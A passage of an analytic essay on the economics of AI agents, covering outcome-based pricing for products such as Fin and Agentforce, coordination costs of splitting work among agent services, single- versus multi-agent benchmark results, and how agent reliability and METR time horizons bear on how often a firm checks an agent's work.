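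Outcome pricing moves the cost of failure to the vendor, which affects which work the vendor will want to take on. Suppose each attempt costs a vendor $0.20 in computation and each success earns $0.99. Attempts are profitable on average if more than about 20% of them succeed. Below that rate, the vendor does better to pass the customer to a human straight away. The buyer may be happy with this, but will still need people for the hard cases.

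### Paying for what can be measured

Few measured outcomes include everything a buyer wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) showed that paying for only the measurable part can be worse than paying a fixed wage. The paper discusses proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. It also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography class answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

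In their model, a worker divides effort among several activities, written t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only noisy signals x = μ(t) + ε and pays a fixed amount plus αᵀx, where α is the list of rates paid for each signal. The worker chooses t to maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The best contract takes that response into account and maximises

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

B is the benefit to the employer, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and Σ describes how noisy the signals are. The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend on luck.

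Incentive pay can misdirect effort when B depends on an activity that no signal captures. Suppose the worker cares how much effort the job takes but not how it is divided, and the employer can measure quantity but not quality. Any reward for quantity then draws effort away from quality, because the worker can earn more without working harder by moving an hour from quality to quantity. If quality matters enough, the best rate for quantity is zero. More generally, the harder one activity is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for others that compete with it for the worker's attention.

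An AI vendor also has to divide limited engineering time and computing power. If the wholesaler pays $1 for every payment matched, the vendor earns $1 when its service matches the $1,150 payment to the wrong invoice, and nothing when the service sets that payment aside as doubtful. A fixed monthly fee removes the incentive to match doubtful payments, but it also gives the vendor less reason to try hard.

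Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to group tasks by how easy they are to measure. One worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and another does the rest under weaker ones. They use this kind of reasoning to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. The wholesaler could likewise pay per document to have invoices read and pay a bookkeeper a salary to judge disputed credits. This is a reason to buy separate services even when a single agent could do all the work equally well.

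They also found that restrictions can replace incentives. An employer who can't measure performance well can limit what else the worker may do, much as the owner can cap the payments an agent makes.

### What Fin and Agentforce cost

Customer support has gone furthest with outcome pricing, partly because vendors can count conversations. The best-documented example is Fin, a support agent from the Irish company Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in May 2026. A business pays $0.99 when Fin resolves a customer's problem, according to Sher's help page *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The business pays at most once per conversation, no matter how many questions the customer asks or how many steps Fin takes.

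This pricing makes an agent look like a bounded service to the buyer, but it limits only the bill. Fin can still read and change records in the buyer's other systems, and refunding the $0.99 charge would not undo a bad change. Legal responsibility for the damage is a separate matter.

The definition of a result also favors the seller. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if they leave frustrated. When a business uses Fin with another company's support software, the customer must be silent for 24 hours before Fin counts the conversation as resolved. The business pays nothing if the customer asks for a human or never replies to a clarifying question, and Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. These rules are reasonable, but silence is weak evidence of satisfaction,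 and the seller's software decides which conversations count.

Those businesses also pay at least $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions. A small shop that gets only five resolutions in a month pays $9.80 for each, so it still bears much of the risk that Fin won't be useful.

The $0.99 price has held since Fin's launch in 2023, according to *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, a blog post by another vendor, My AskAI. But Intercom now charges it in more cases. In March 2026, Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* announced that the company would also charge when Fin gathers information, takes action and then hands over to a human as the business had configured it to. Intercom said that Fin resolved 67% of conversations on average. At that rate, a business with 1,000 conversations would have paid $663.30 under the old definition. If another 100 ended in a configured handover, it would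 now pay $762.30. The handovers save staff time, but they raise the bill by about 15% with no change in the listed price.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has priced its AI agents by the conversation, the action and the resolution. It first charged $2 per conversation for its agent platform, Agentforce. In May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a record, and justified the change by comparing a lawyer at $300 an hour with a teenager who mows lawns for $30 (Salesforce, 2025). In 2026 it introduced Help Agent, a ready-made support agent that costs $2 per resolution, with no charge if the customer asks for a human or leaves unhappy. The trade site Salesforce Ben reported that this pricing would be available from July.

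| Product | Listed price in 2026 | Does the buyer pay if the problem stays unsolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Fin, resolution or configured handover | $0.99 | Generally no, but silence after an answer counts as solved |
| Fin, qualified sales prospect | $9.99 | Not applicable |
| Agentforce, standard action | $0.10 | Yes |
| Agentforce, conversation | $2 | Yes |
| Agentforce, unlimited use by employees | $125 per user per month | Yes |
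| Agentforce Help Agent, resolution | $2 | No |

The choice of unit can greatly change what a buyer pays. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* gives an example in which 20 customers a day ask where their orders are and each answer takes two actions, which costs $120 a month when the buyer pays per action. At $2 per conversation, the same 600 requests would cost $1,200. With Help Agent, where the buyer pays only for resolved requests, they would cost $840 if 70% were resolved, the share Salesforce claims for its own help site. The $120 excludes some charges, such as those for Salesforce's data service, which Help Agent customers do not pay separately. Even so, a buyer with simple, predictable requests who pays per resolution is probably paying a lot for protection against failure.

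In June 2026, Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. TechTarget's *Salesforce plans to acquire Fin agentic customer service AI* reports that the deal is expected to close between November 2026 and January 2027, and that Salesforce also bought M3ter, whose software meters and bills for usage. So Salesforce evidently doesn't expect outcome pricing to replace metering.

### How far outcome pricing has spread

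The best independent figure comes from Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*. In the analyst firm's survey of 830 business software decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 18.7% of enterprises used outcome-based pricing. That is a substantial minority for a fairly new way to buy software. But one survey can't show how fast the practice is growing, and a firm may use outcome-based pricing for only a small part of what it buys.

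More vendors are offering outcome-based pricing. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* names Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems, and expects haggling over definitions. *From Labor Arbitrage to Platform-Led Outcomes* (2026), by another analyst firm, IDC, lists Sierra, which sells customer service agents, and Harvey, which sells legal AI, among companies that offer outcome-based prices and promise to automate 60% to 80% of traditional contract work.

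OpenAI and Anthropic still sell much of their AI by subscription or by the token. According to PYMNTS's *The Services Budget Is AI's Biggest Prize*, Anthropic's growth up to April 2026 came mainly from businesses and startups using its API, which lets other companies' software call its models. Anthropic bills that use by the token, so a support company that builds on its models and charges per resolution has to pay for failed attempts that bring in no revenue.

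*Teaming Up with AI* suggests that outcome pricing could spread because buyers like it. It also describes a future in which a few AI companies dominate and only buyers with enough market power can negotiate such terms.

### Selling finished work

Some vendors have gone further and sell the work itself instead of software for the people who do it. PYMNTS gives the example of a company that spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $100,000 on the firm that closes its books. A vendor that uses agents to close the books competes for the $100,000.

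Work that a company already outsources is the easiest to take over. The company has a budget for it and is used to judging the result without supervising the steps. Changing suppliers is also much simpler than reorganising a department. PYMNTS lists insurance brokerage, medical billing, routine legal work, accounting and IT support as examples.

PYMNTS reports that AI contracts increasingly resemble agreements for outsourced services, with targets for accuracy and financial errors instead of a guarantee that the software will be running. Vendors may charge per transaction or take a percentage of the savings. Some buyers have asked for a share of later productivity gains, because a vendor paid a fixed price per result earns more when its costs fall.

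The venture capital firm Sequoia says that about six dollars are spent on services for every dollar spent on software, PYMNTS reports. Even if this investor's claim is accurate, it doesn't measure what AI vendors could earn. Some of the spending pays for work that AI can't yet do, and if agents do the rest more cheaply, competition should reduce the total.

Vendors also still need people to deliver finished work. They send engineers into client firms to learn how the work is done, rebuild it around an agent and set up checks for errors. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a venture to do this.

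PYMNTS expects the lasting business to be in cases that need judgement, context and years of knowledge about a particular company. In these cases, buyers can specify the least in advance, and counting results misses most of what matters. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, charging by outcome will work poorly here, and vendors that take on this work will probably charge much of the price as a fixed fee.

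## The cost of splitting work among several services

A vendor that charges $300 to close September's books still has to choose between one agent and six services, and so does a wholesaler that closes its own books. A specialised service may be cheaper or better at its own step, but someone has to connect the services, check that their results agree, and give each one the information it needs about the others' work.

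Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek built a simple model of these costs in *The Headless Firm*:

total coordination cost = integration + verification + governance

Integration cost is the cost of building and maintaining connections between systems, and verification cost is the cost of checking that work is right. Governance covers audits and policy checks, such as confirming that the owner approved a payment of more than $5,000. The model assumes that governance costs the same per task however the services connect, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This assumption slightly favors splitting the work, since many firms review the security and contract terms of every new vendor.

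### Twenty providers and 190 connections

If each of 20 providers needs a custom link to every other, someone has to build and maintain 190 links (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and a twenty-first provider adds 20 more. With a protocol, a shared technical standard, each provider connects only once, so 20 providers need 20 links and the twenty-first adds one. Custom links therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of providers, while protocol links grow in proportion to that number.

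The figure of 190 is a worst case. Six accounting services could have 15 links between them, but the service that drafts the owner's report doesn't need to connect to the bank. If a bookkeeper transfers every result by hand, each service connects only to her, which makes six links. A protocol mainly saves the wholesaler the custom work on each link, which someone would otherwise repeat whenever the firm changed vendors.

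The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects models to tools and data. Suppose the wholesaler's bank runs an MCP server, a small program that connects the bank's systems to AI applications. When an application connects, the server sends it, on request, each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs the tool needs, such as an account number and two dates. The application passes these descriptions to the model. If the model needs September's transactions, it writes a request in the required format, the application sends it, and the server returns the records. The ledger's vendor can write its own server without knowing anything about the bank, and any agent that supports MCP can then use both.

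Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a message. The receiving agent can then open a task and report its progress, for example that it is still working, needs more information or has finished. This suits jobs such as chasing receipts, which may take five days. The agent that asked for the receipts gets the finished result but doesn't see the other agent's memory or tools.

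These protocols standardise how systems exchange messages, but the messages can still be bad. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the descriptions of MCP tools varied wildly in quality, and that a poor one could lead an agent to take a completely wrong approach. Anthropic's engineers had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Testing and correcting a new connection may therefore take much longer than building it.

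### What happened with microservices

Software companies have divided work this way before. In the 2000s, many broke large programs into services that called one another over a network, an approach known as service-oriented architecture. Microservices, which became popular in the 2010s, are smaller services that separate teams can update on their own schedules. An online shop might have one for stock, one for payments and one for deliveries.

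Klein and Wieczorek list the problems that companies encountered. A message over a network can arrive late or not at all, and one slow service can hold up every service that depends on it. Data formats change, so engineers have to keep updating the services that use them. Two services can exchange a field called "amount" even though one includes sales tax and the other leaves it out. If the ledger service records a payment that the bank then rejects, another step has to reverse the entry, whereas a single program can make both actions succeed or fail together. Engineers call the total extra burden the "microservices premium".

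The most relevant failure is the Enterprise Service Bus, a central system through which all of a company's services exchanged messages. Each service needed only one connection, but maintaining those connections took more work than you would expect from the count above. The bus translated every message into a rigid common format, and its translation rules broke whenever a service at either end changed.

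Klein and Wieczorek argue that language models remove this problem, because a model can work out that one vendor's "amount due" is another vendor's "invoice total", and can rewrite a connector when a format changes. This is the best reason to expect a different result this time. However, the old translation rules often failed visibly, while a model that wrongly guesses that an amount includes tax will produce a ledger that looks normal. Klein and Wieczorek concede that failures shift from wrong error codes to wrong outcomes, which are harder to monitor and to dispute afterwards.

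Many large companies kept their microservices despite the added complexity because hundreds of programmers could work without waiting for each other. A wholesaler with one bookkeeper has no such delays to reduce.

### Checking that the pieces agree

For a task that involves k providers, Klein and Wieczorek put the cost of verification at

v(k) = b·kᵞ + d·q·k²

The term b·kᵞ covers checks on each provider's work in isolation, such as whether every invoice has a date and a total. The exponent γ depends on how much the firm can reuse those checks. At γ = 0, one set of checks serves any number of providers, and at γ = 1, every extra provider needs as much new checking as the last. The term d·q·k² covers checks on results that have to agree with each other, where q is the amount of coupling, from 0 to 1. The coefficients b and d set the price of each type of check.

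Suppose k = 6, γ = 0.5, and b = d = 1. The checks on individual services cost √6, or about 2.45. If q = 0.5, the checks for agreement cost 0.5 × 36 = 18, which is 88% of the total.

The figure of 18 doesn't follow from the paper's derivation. In that derivation, every pair of the m coupled providers needs reconciling, so the cost grows with m². The coupled share, q, is m/k, where k is the total number of providers. Substituting qk for m gives q²k², but the paper's formula has qk². With three coupled services out of six, m² is 9, but the formula gives 18. Counting the pairs directly gives only three, one for each pairing of matching, posting and paying.

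| Coupled services, out of six | Formula, qk² | Derivation, m² | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 15 |

The formula overstates the derived cost most when coupling is low, where the authors expect separate services to do well, so correcting it would help their case. They also suggest reading q as the probability that a task needs any reconciling, and the formula works on that reading. If q is 0.5, half the tasks need all six services reconciled at a cost of 36, the other half need none, and the average cost is 18.

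Their condition for when dividing the work stops being worthwhile is harder to defend. They say this happens if q grows in proportion to the number of providers in the market, but q is a share or a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If it rose by 0.05 with every provider, it would reach 1 at the twentieth. The more realistic danger is that each task starts to involve more providers. At q = 0.5, going from six services to twelve raises the cost of checking for agreement from 18 to 72, but the cost of the individual checks only from 2.45 to 3.46. So a market with thousands of services isn't a problem for a firm whose tasks each use six of them.

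Firms could test two of the model's predictions with their own records. Connecting one more provider through a protocol should take about the same effort however many the firm already has, and coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number of providers grows. So far the authors offer anecdotes rather than measurements, such as that developers can often connect a new tool through MCP with a small, fixed amount of effort, and can swap one search provider for another without users noticing. They also disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this market, which gives them an interest in the model but doesn't make them wrong.

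They expect separate services to work when most of them only read data or make changes that are easy to undo. They expect trouble with safety-critical control systems and with core ledgers, where entries have to agree exactly. The wholesaler's books are a small ledger of this kind. This approach also requires a firm to know how its own work gets done, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. For example, the bookkeeper knows that one supplier settles breakages by email.

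The model's main limitation is that it compares only two ways of connecting separate services. It has no term for giving the whole job to one agent, so it can't show whether the wholesaler should divide the work at all.

### What gets lost between agents

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) starts from the comparison that Klein and Wieczorek leave out. Liu defines "contextual transaction cost" as the cost of making task information usable when it passes from one agent to another. All six of its components appear in the case of the broken crate.

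| Component | In September's accounts |
|---|---|
| Tokens and delay | Several services read the same list of transactions again |
| Handovers | The matching service passes a doubtful payment to the bookkeeper, who passes it to the posting service |
| Compression loss | "Unmatched, $50 short" leaves out the email about the crate |
| Drift in meaning | "$50 short" turns into "$50 still owed" |
| Verification | The bookkeeper compares the ledger with the list of payments |
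| Governance | Someone records who accepted the credit |

Liu weights each component and adds up the results over every step of the job. The components have no common unit, so the total depends heavily on the weights.

Calling this a transaction cost is slightly misleading because transaction costs come from using a market, and this cost arises even when one firm owns all six services. A single agent avoids most of it but not all, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Anthropic's research agent saves its plan to a separate memory early on because its window cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. An agent working through a month of transactions will also have to rely on its own notes, and a note that reads "unmatched, $50 short" will help it no more than it would help another agent.

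Liu simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven forms of organisation and scored each form on quality times the chance of success, divided by a measure of cost. A pipeline, in which each agent hands its result to the next, scored about a third lower than a single agent. A committee that debated in free text scored close to zero. Decentralised agents that contracted with each other, the arrangement most like buying separate services, scored no better or worse than a single agent. Agents that shared one written record scored about 59% higher than a single agent, and a system that chose the form of organisation to suit each task scored 89% higher.

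These results mostly follow from Liu's assumptions. The simulation is set up so that coupling and ambiguity increase the overhead of handovers, and the score penalises that overhead.

Liu also ran a small number of real tasks in software repair, legal review, literature synthesis and answering questions about long documents. With three commercial models, the single agent had the highest efficiency score, at 81, against 54 for the adaptive system, 45 for the shared record and 40 for the pipeline. The shared record produced slightly better work, with a quality score of 94 against the single agent's 92. With two weaker open models, a pipeline raised quality from 69 to 76, but this meant only five successes out of eight instead of four. With 8 or 12 runs of each form, these results are only suggestive, but the ranking from the simulation did not hold on these tasks.

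### One agent against several

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), in which Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested a single agent and four team designs on six sets of tasks. They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. All the designs had the same tools and instructions and, in principle, the same computing budget, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

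In the independent design, three agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned work to three agents and reviewed their results. In the decentralised design, three agents debated for three rounds. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

| Work (benchmark) | One agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change, best to worst team |
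|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% to +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% to −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% to −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% to −19% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% to −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% to −70% |

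On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied enormously, and the records of individual runs help explain why. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of steps before it got very deep. In Minecraft, a single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team split the job among three agents, though only one did work that mattered. The first researched the recipe, the second checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third made the wall.

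The 70% loss came from dividing a three-step job among three agents, which no sensible engineer would do, so it illustrates the danger of bad division more than the usual loss from dividing work. The results for software and command-line work are less certain than the others because they are based on 20 tasks each.

Teams also took far more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than single agents. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrids 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large team more than triples the turns. They also calculate that a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as a centralised or decentralised team, and five times as many as a hybrid. These ratios seem inconsistent with their statement that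 all the designs used the same number of tokens, since most of the designs succeeded about equally often. The turn counts are probably more reliable.

They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures create, not increases in the number of failed tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% for one agent, and centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as one agent.

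### Do stronger models still need teams?

Coordination has little to add when one agent already does a job well. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less firmly. In their model, the effect appears as an interaction between a single agent's success and the number of agents, which loses significance (p = 0.105) once they account for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The coefficient that remains significant shows only that all systems do better on tasks where one agent does well, which would be true even if teams always helped.

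The 45% rule fit 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. Office tasks were an exception: a single agent succeeded at 63% of them, and the best teams still did slightly better. The rule is a reasonable guide, but a firm shouldn't choose a design based on it without running a test.

Kim and colleagues later repeated the web research tasks with three newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash 34% and 48%. Teams still helped all three, although the model that did best alone gained the least. Their formula had predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it wasn't the best for any of them. Stronger models have appeared since, so many more tasks will now fall above the 45% line, if the line is real.

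The most-quoted result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic, which reported in June 2025 that a team of several Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. For example, when asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

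But the team also used far more tokens. Agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Kim and colleagues, who tried to hold the budget equal, found a gain of only 9% on similar work. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but much of the team's 90% gain probably came from reading more. A team is still useful because a single agent would fill its context window long before it had read what a dozen agents can read, and splitting the work is one of the few ways to use that many tokens on a single question. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

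Anthropic sells tokens and ran the test itself, which is a reason for caution about the headline figure. It did, however, advise against using teams of agents for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it said includes most programming.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger teams of agents building a web application. As the team grew, the number of tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, and then rose. The total kept rising throughout, and the customer pays for all the tokens, so a team of eight costs more than a smaller one. The authors treat eight as the efficient size, but it would be worth paying for only if the application came out better or sooner.

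### How teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found that teams of agents often gained very little over single agents on standard benchmarks. They had six experts examine seven popular systems for running such teams on more than 200 tasks. They derived a list of failures from a close reading of 150 runs, then used it to label more than 1,600. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the list as 14 types of failure in three groups, covering system design, misunderstandings between agents, and checking of the result.

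The broken crate could produce any of these failures. It is a design fault that nobody told the matching service to look in the mailbox. The posting service might take "$50 short" to mean that the wholesaler still owes money. And if each service checks only its own output, nobody notices that the ledger and the supplier's payment disagree. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can come from the way components interact even when every component works as designed, and here all six services did what the wholesaler bought them to do.

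Adding more agents to check the work can make the result worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents had to estimate a probability. In a pipeline, the later agents committed to a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a group whose members criticised each other's answers, pressure to agree overrode a minority that was right. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

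Lists of failures have a similar limit. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents recover from the same confusion. Cemri and colleagues' list covers teams, but a single agent also commits some of the failures on it, such as ignoring an instruction. The experiments that use a single agent as a baseline are better evidence of what is lost by dividing the work.

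An orchestrator catches some of these mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, errors from overlooking something already established fell from a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2% down to 8.3% under centralised coordination. Hybrid teams, whose agents communicated the most, had by far the most errors from misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4%.

### Which parts of the accounts to divide

Chasing receipts is the easiest part of September's accounts to divide. If 40 suppliers owe the wholesaler receipts, 40 copies of an agent can each write to one supplier, and a missing receipt from one doesn't affect the others. Reading invoices is similar. Both tasks resemble the financial analysis and the search for board members, where agents could gather material separately and someone could easily combine it.

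Matching, posting and paying are poor tasks to split among services because all three depend on whether the $50 was a credit or a debt. One agent with access to the email can settle that once. If the wholesaler does use separate services here, the design that Klein and Wieczorek recommend limits the damage. Services may read the ledger and propose entries, but only the orchestrator writes to it, after checking each proposal against the firm's rules. The firm can then replace any service without having to sort out ledger entries it made.

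A second agent that reviews the first one's work is useful only if it can catch mistakes the first one missed. Liu's simulation suggests that agents that share a model, instructions and sources tend to repeat each other's errors. The reviewer should therefore check the bank statement and the mailbox, because if it reads only the first agent's summary, it will learn only that the payment was $50 short. How often such a review is worthwhile depends on how reliable the first agent is.

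Buying the cheapest service for each step is also risky. Kim and colleagues tested seven web research teams in which the orchestrator and the agents under it used different models, usually one strong and one weak. On average, these teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Teams with a strong orchestrator and weak agents generally did slightly worse than teams with the reverse arrangement. Anthropic's team of a stronger model directing somewhat weaker ones did well, so the size of the gap between the models probably matters. In the wholesaler's case, a strong orchestrator may not make up for a matching service that misses the crate.

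## How reliability limits the length of unsupervised work

Suppose closing September's books takes an agent 400 actions, and it gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If it gets 99.9% of its actions right, the chance rises to 67%. In general, an agent that succeeds at each action with probability p completes m actions without an error with probability pᵐ. This compounding error is the main reason for a firm to stop an agent periodically and check its work.

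### How often to check

Checks cost money too, so a firm can check too often as well as too rarely. A simple illustration shows what the best interval depends on. Let s be the cost of an action and c the cost of a check. The agent performs m actions, the bookkeeper checks them all, and if anything is wrong the agent does the whole stretch again. Each attempt costs ms + c, and it takes 1/pᵐ attempts on average to get a good one. The cost of each good action is therefore

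(s + c/m) / pᵐ

A longer stretch spreads the cost of the check over more actions, but it is also more likely to fail. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

m = (√(c² + 4sc/λ) − c) / 2s

Here λ = −ln p, which is close to the error rate when errors are rare. In the table below, an action costs 1 unit. If a unit is five cents, a 20-unit check costs a dollar, which pays for about two minutes of a bookkeeper's time.

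| Success rate per action | Cost of a check | Best number of actions between checks | Chance that a stretch passes | Cost per good action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 36 | 70% | 2.23 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 132 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 82% | 1.53 |

Better reliability lengthens unsupervised runs and cheaper checks shorten them, though both save money. A firm that lets its agent run for a long time may therefore have a very reliable agent or just expensive checks. Even when checks are expensive, at 99% reliability per action it never pays to go much beyond 100 actions without a check, because too many stretches would fail. The interval does not have to be exact, since checking every 18 or 72 actions instead of every 36 raises the cost by less than a fifth.

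The illustration assumes that checks catch every error and that errors do no harm outside the stretch. If the bookkeeper instead misses one in ten bad stretches, about 4% of the 36-action stretches she accepts contain an error. Checking every 18 actions would reduce that to about 2%, but she would accept twice as many stretches, so almost as many errors would reach the ledger. She would do better to improve the check, for example by comparing the entries with the bank statement.

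Errors that do harm before anyone checks are a bigger problem. Suppose that in every failed stretch the agent also sends a supplier $50 that the wholesaler can't get back. The best interval between checks falls from 36 actions to 17, but each good action now costs 68 cents instead of 11. Keeping the interval at 36 would cost 72 cents, so the extra checks save only 4 cents per good action, because the money is already gone by the time the bookkeeper looks. The wholesaler should check each payment before the agent sends it, and can then check the harmless work less often.

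### Time horizons and half-lives

Measuring p directly is hard, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as one action. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures whole tasks instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model about six times on every task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

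A 12-hour time horizon describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because the problems could be divided among many people. Most of September's accounts also consist of separate short tasks, such as matching each of 400 ordinary payments. But working out why the ledger and the bank disagree by $50 can be one fairly long task, because each discovery changes where to look next.

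The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of these measurements. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of actions. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

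S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The agent then has a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted the original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer number to estimate.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). The measured ratios are lower. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below come from tdo (2025), a forum post in *tdko's Shortform* that relays METR's results.

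| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

On METR's older set of tasks, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but the 80% horizon did not even double. This is a problem for anyone who uses the better-known 50% figure to judge how long to leave an agent alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found that the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate over several years, every 207 and 204 days. Results from four models on a noisy test don't overturn that finding, but a firm that needs four successes out of five should look at the 80% horizon.

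### Why the simple model misses

Ord anticipated one reason in a footnote. Some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human work, and averaging easy and hard tasks distorts the curve. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 20 minutes on the other half, and each task follows Ord's model exactly. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks is then about 73 minutes and its 80% horizon about 14, a ratio of 0.19. Failures on the hard tasks bring the overall success rate below 80% at short task lengths, but successes on the easy tasks keep it near 50% at much longer ones.

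Real agents show this kind of split. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In the checking illustration, every new attempt had the same chance of success as the last, but with this split, each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the agent never gets right. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance of success on a task drawn from the whole group is 50% on the first attempt, about 17% after one failure, and 10% after two. A firm should therefore give such a task to a person or a different system after a failure or two, instead of letting the agent keep trying.

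Another possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because they make the crucial decisions early. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that Ord himself came to this view in February 2026, in response to curves fitted by Fergus Hamilton. In those curves, the failure rate seemed to fall with task length, more steeply for humans than for models.

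Zhao shows that such curves can't settle the matter. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β). If β is below 1, which means a ratio below a quarter, then failure rates that stay constant, fall or rise within each task can all produce exactly the same curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is well below that threshold. It says nothing about whether the agent gets steadier as it works.

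Running the same task several times can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. If the rate rises during the task, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours, and if the rate falls, that task is longer. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results suggested a rising rate.

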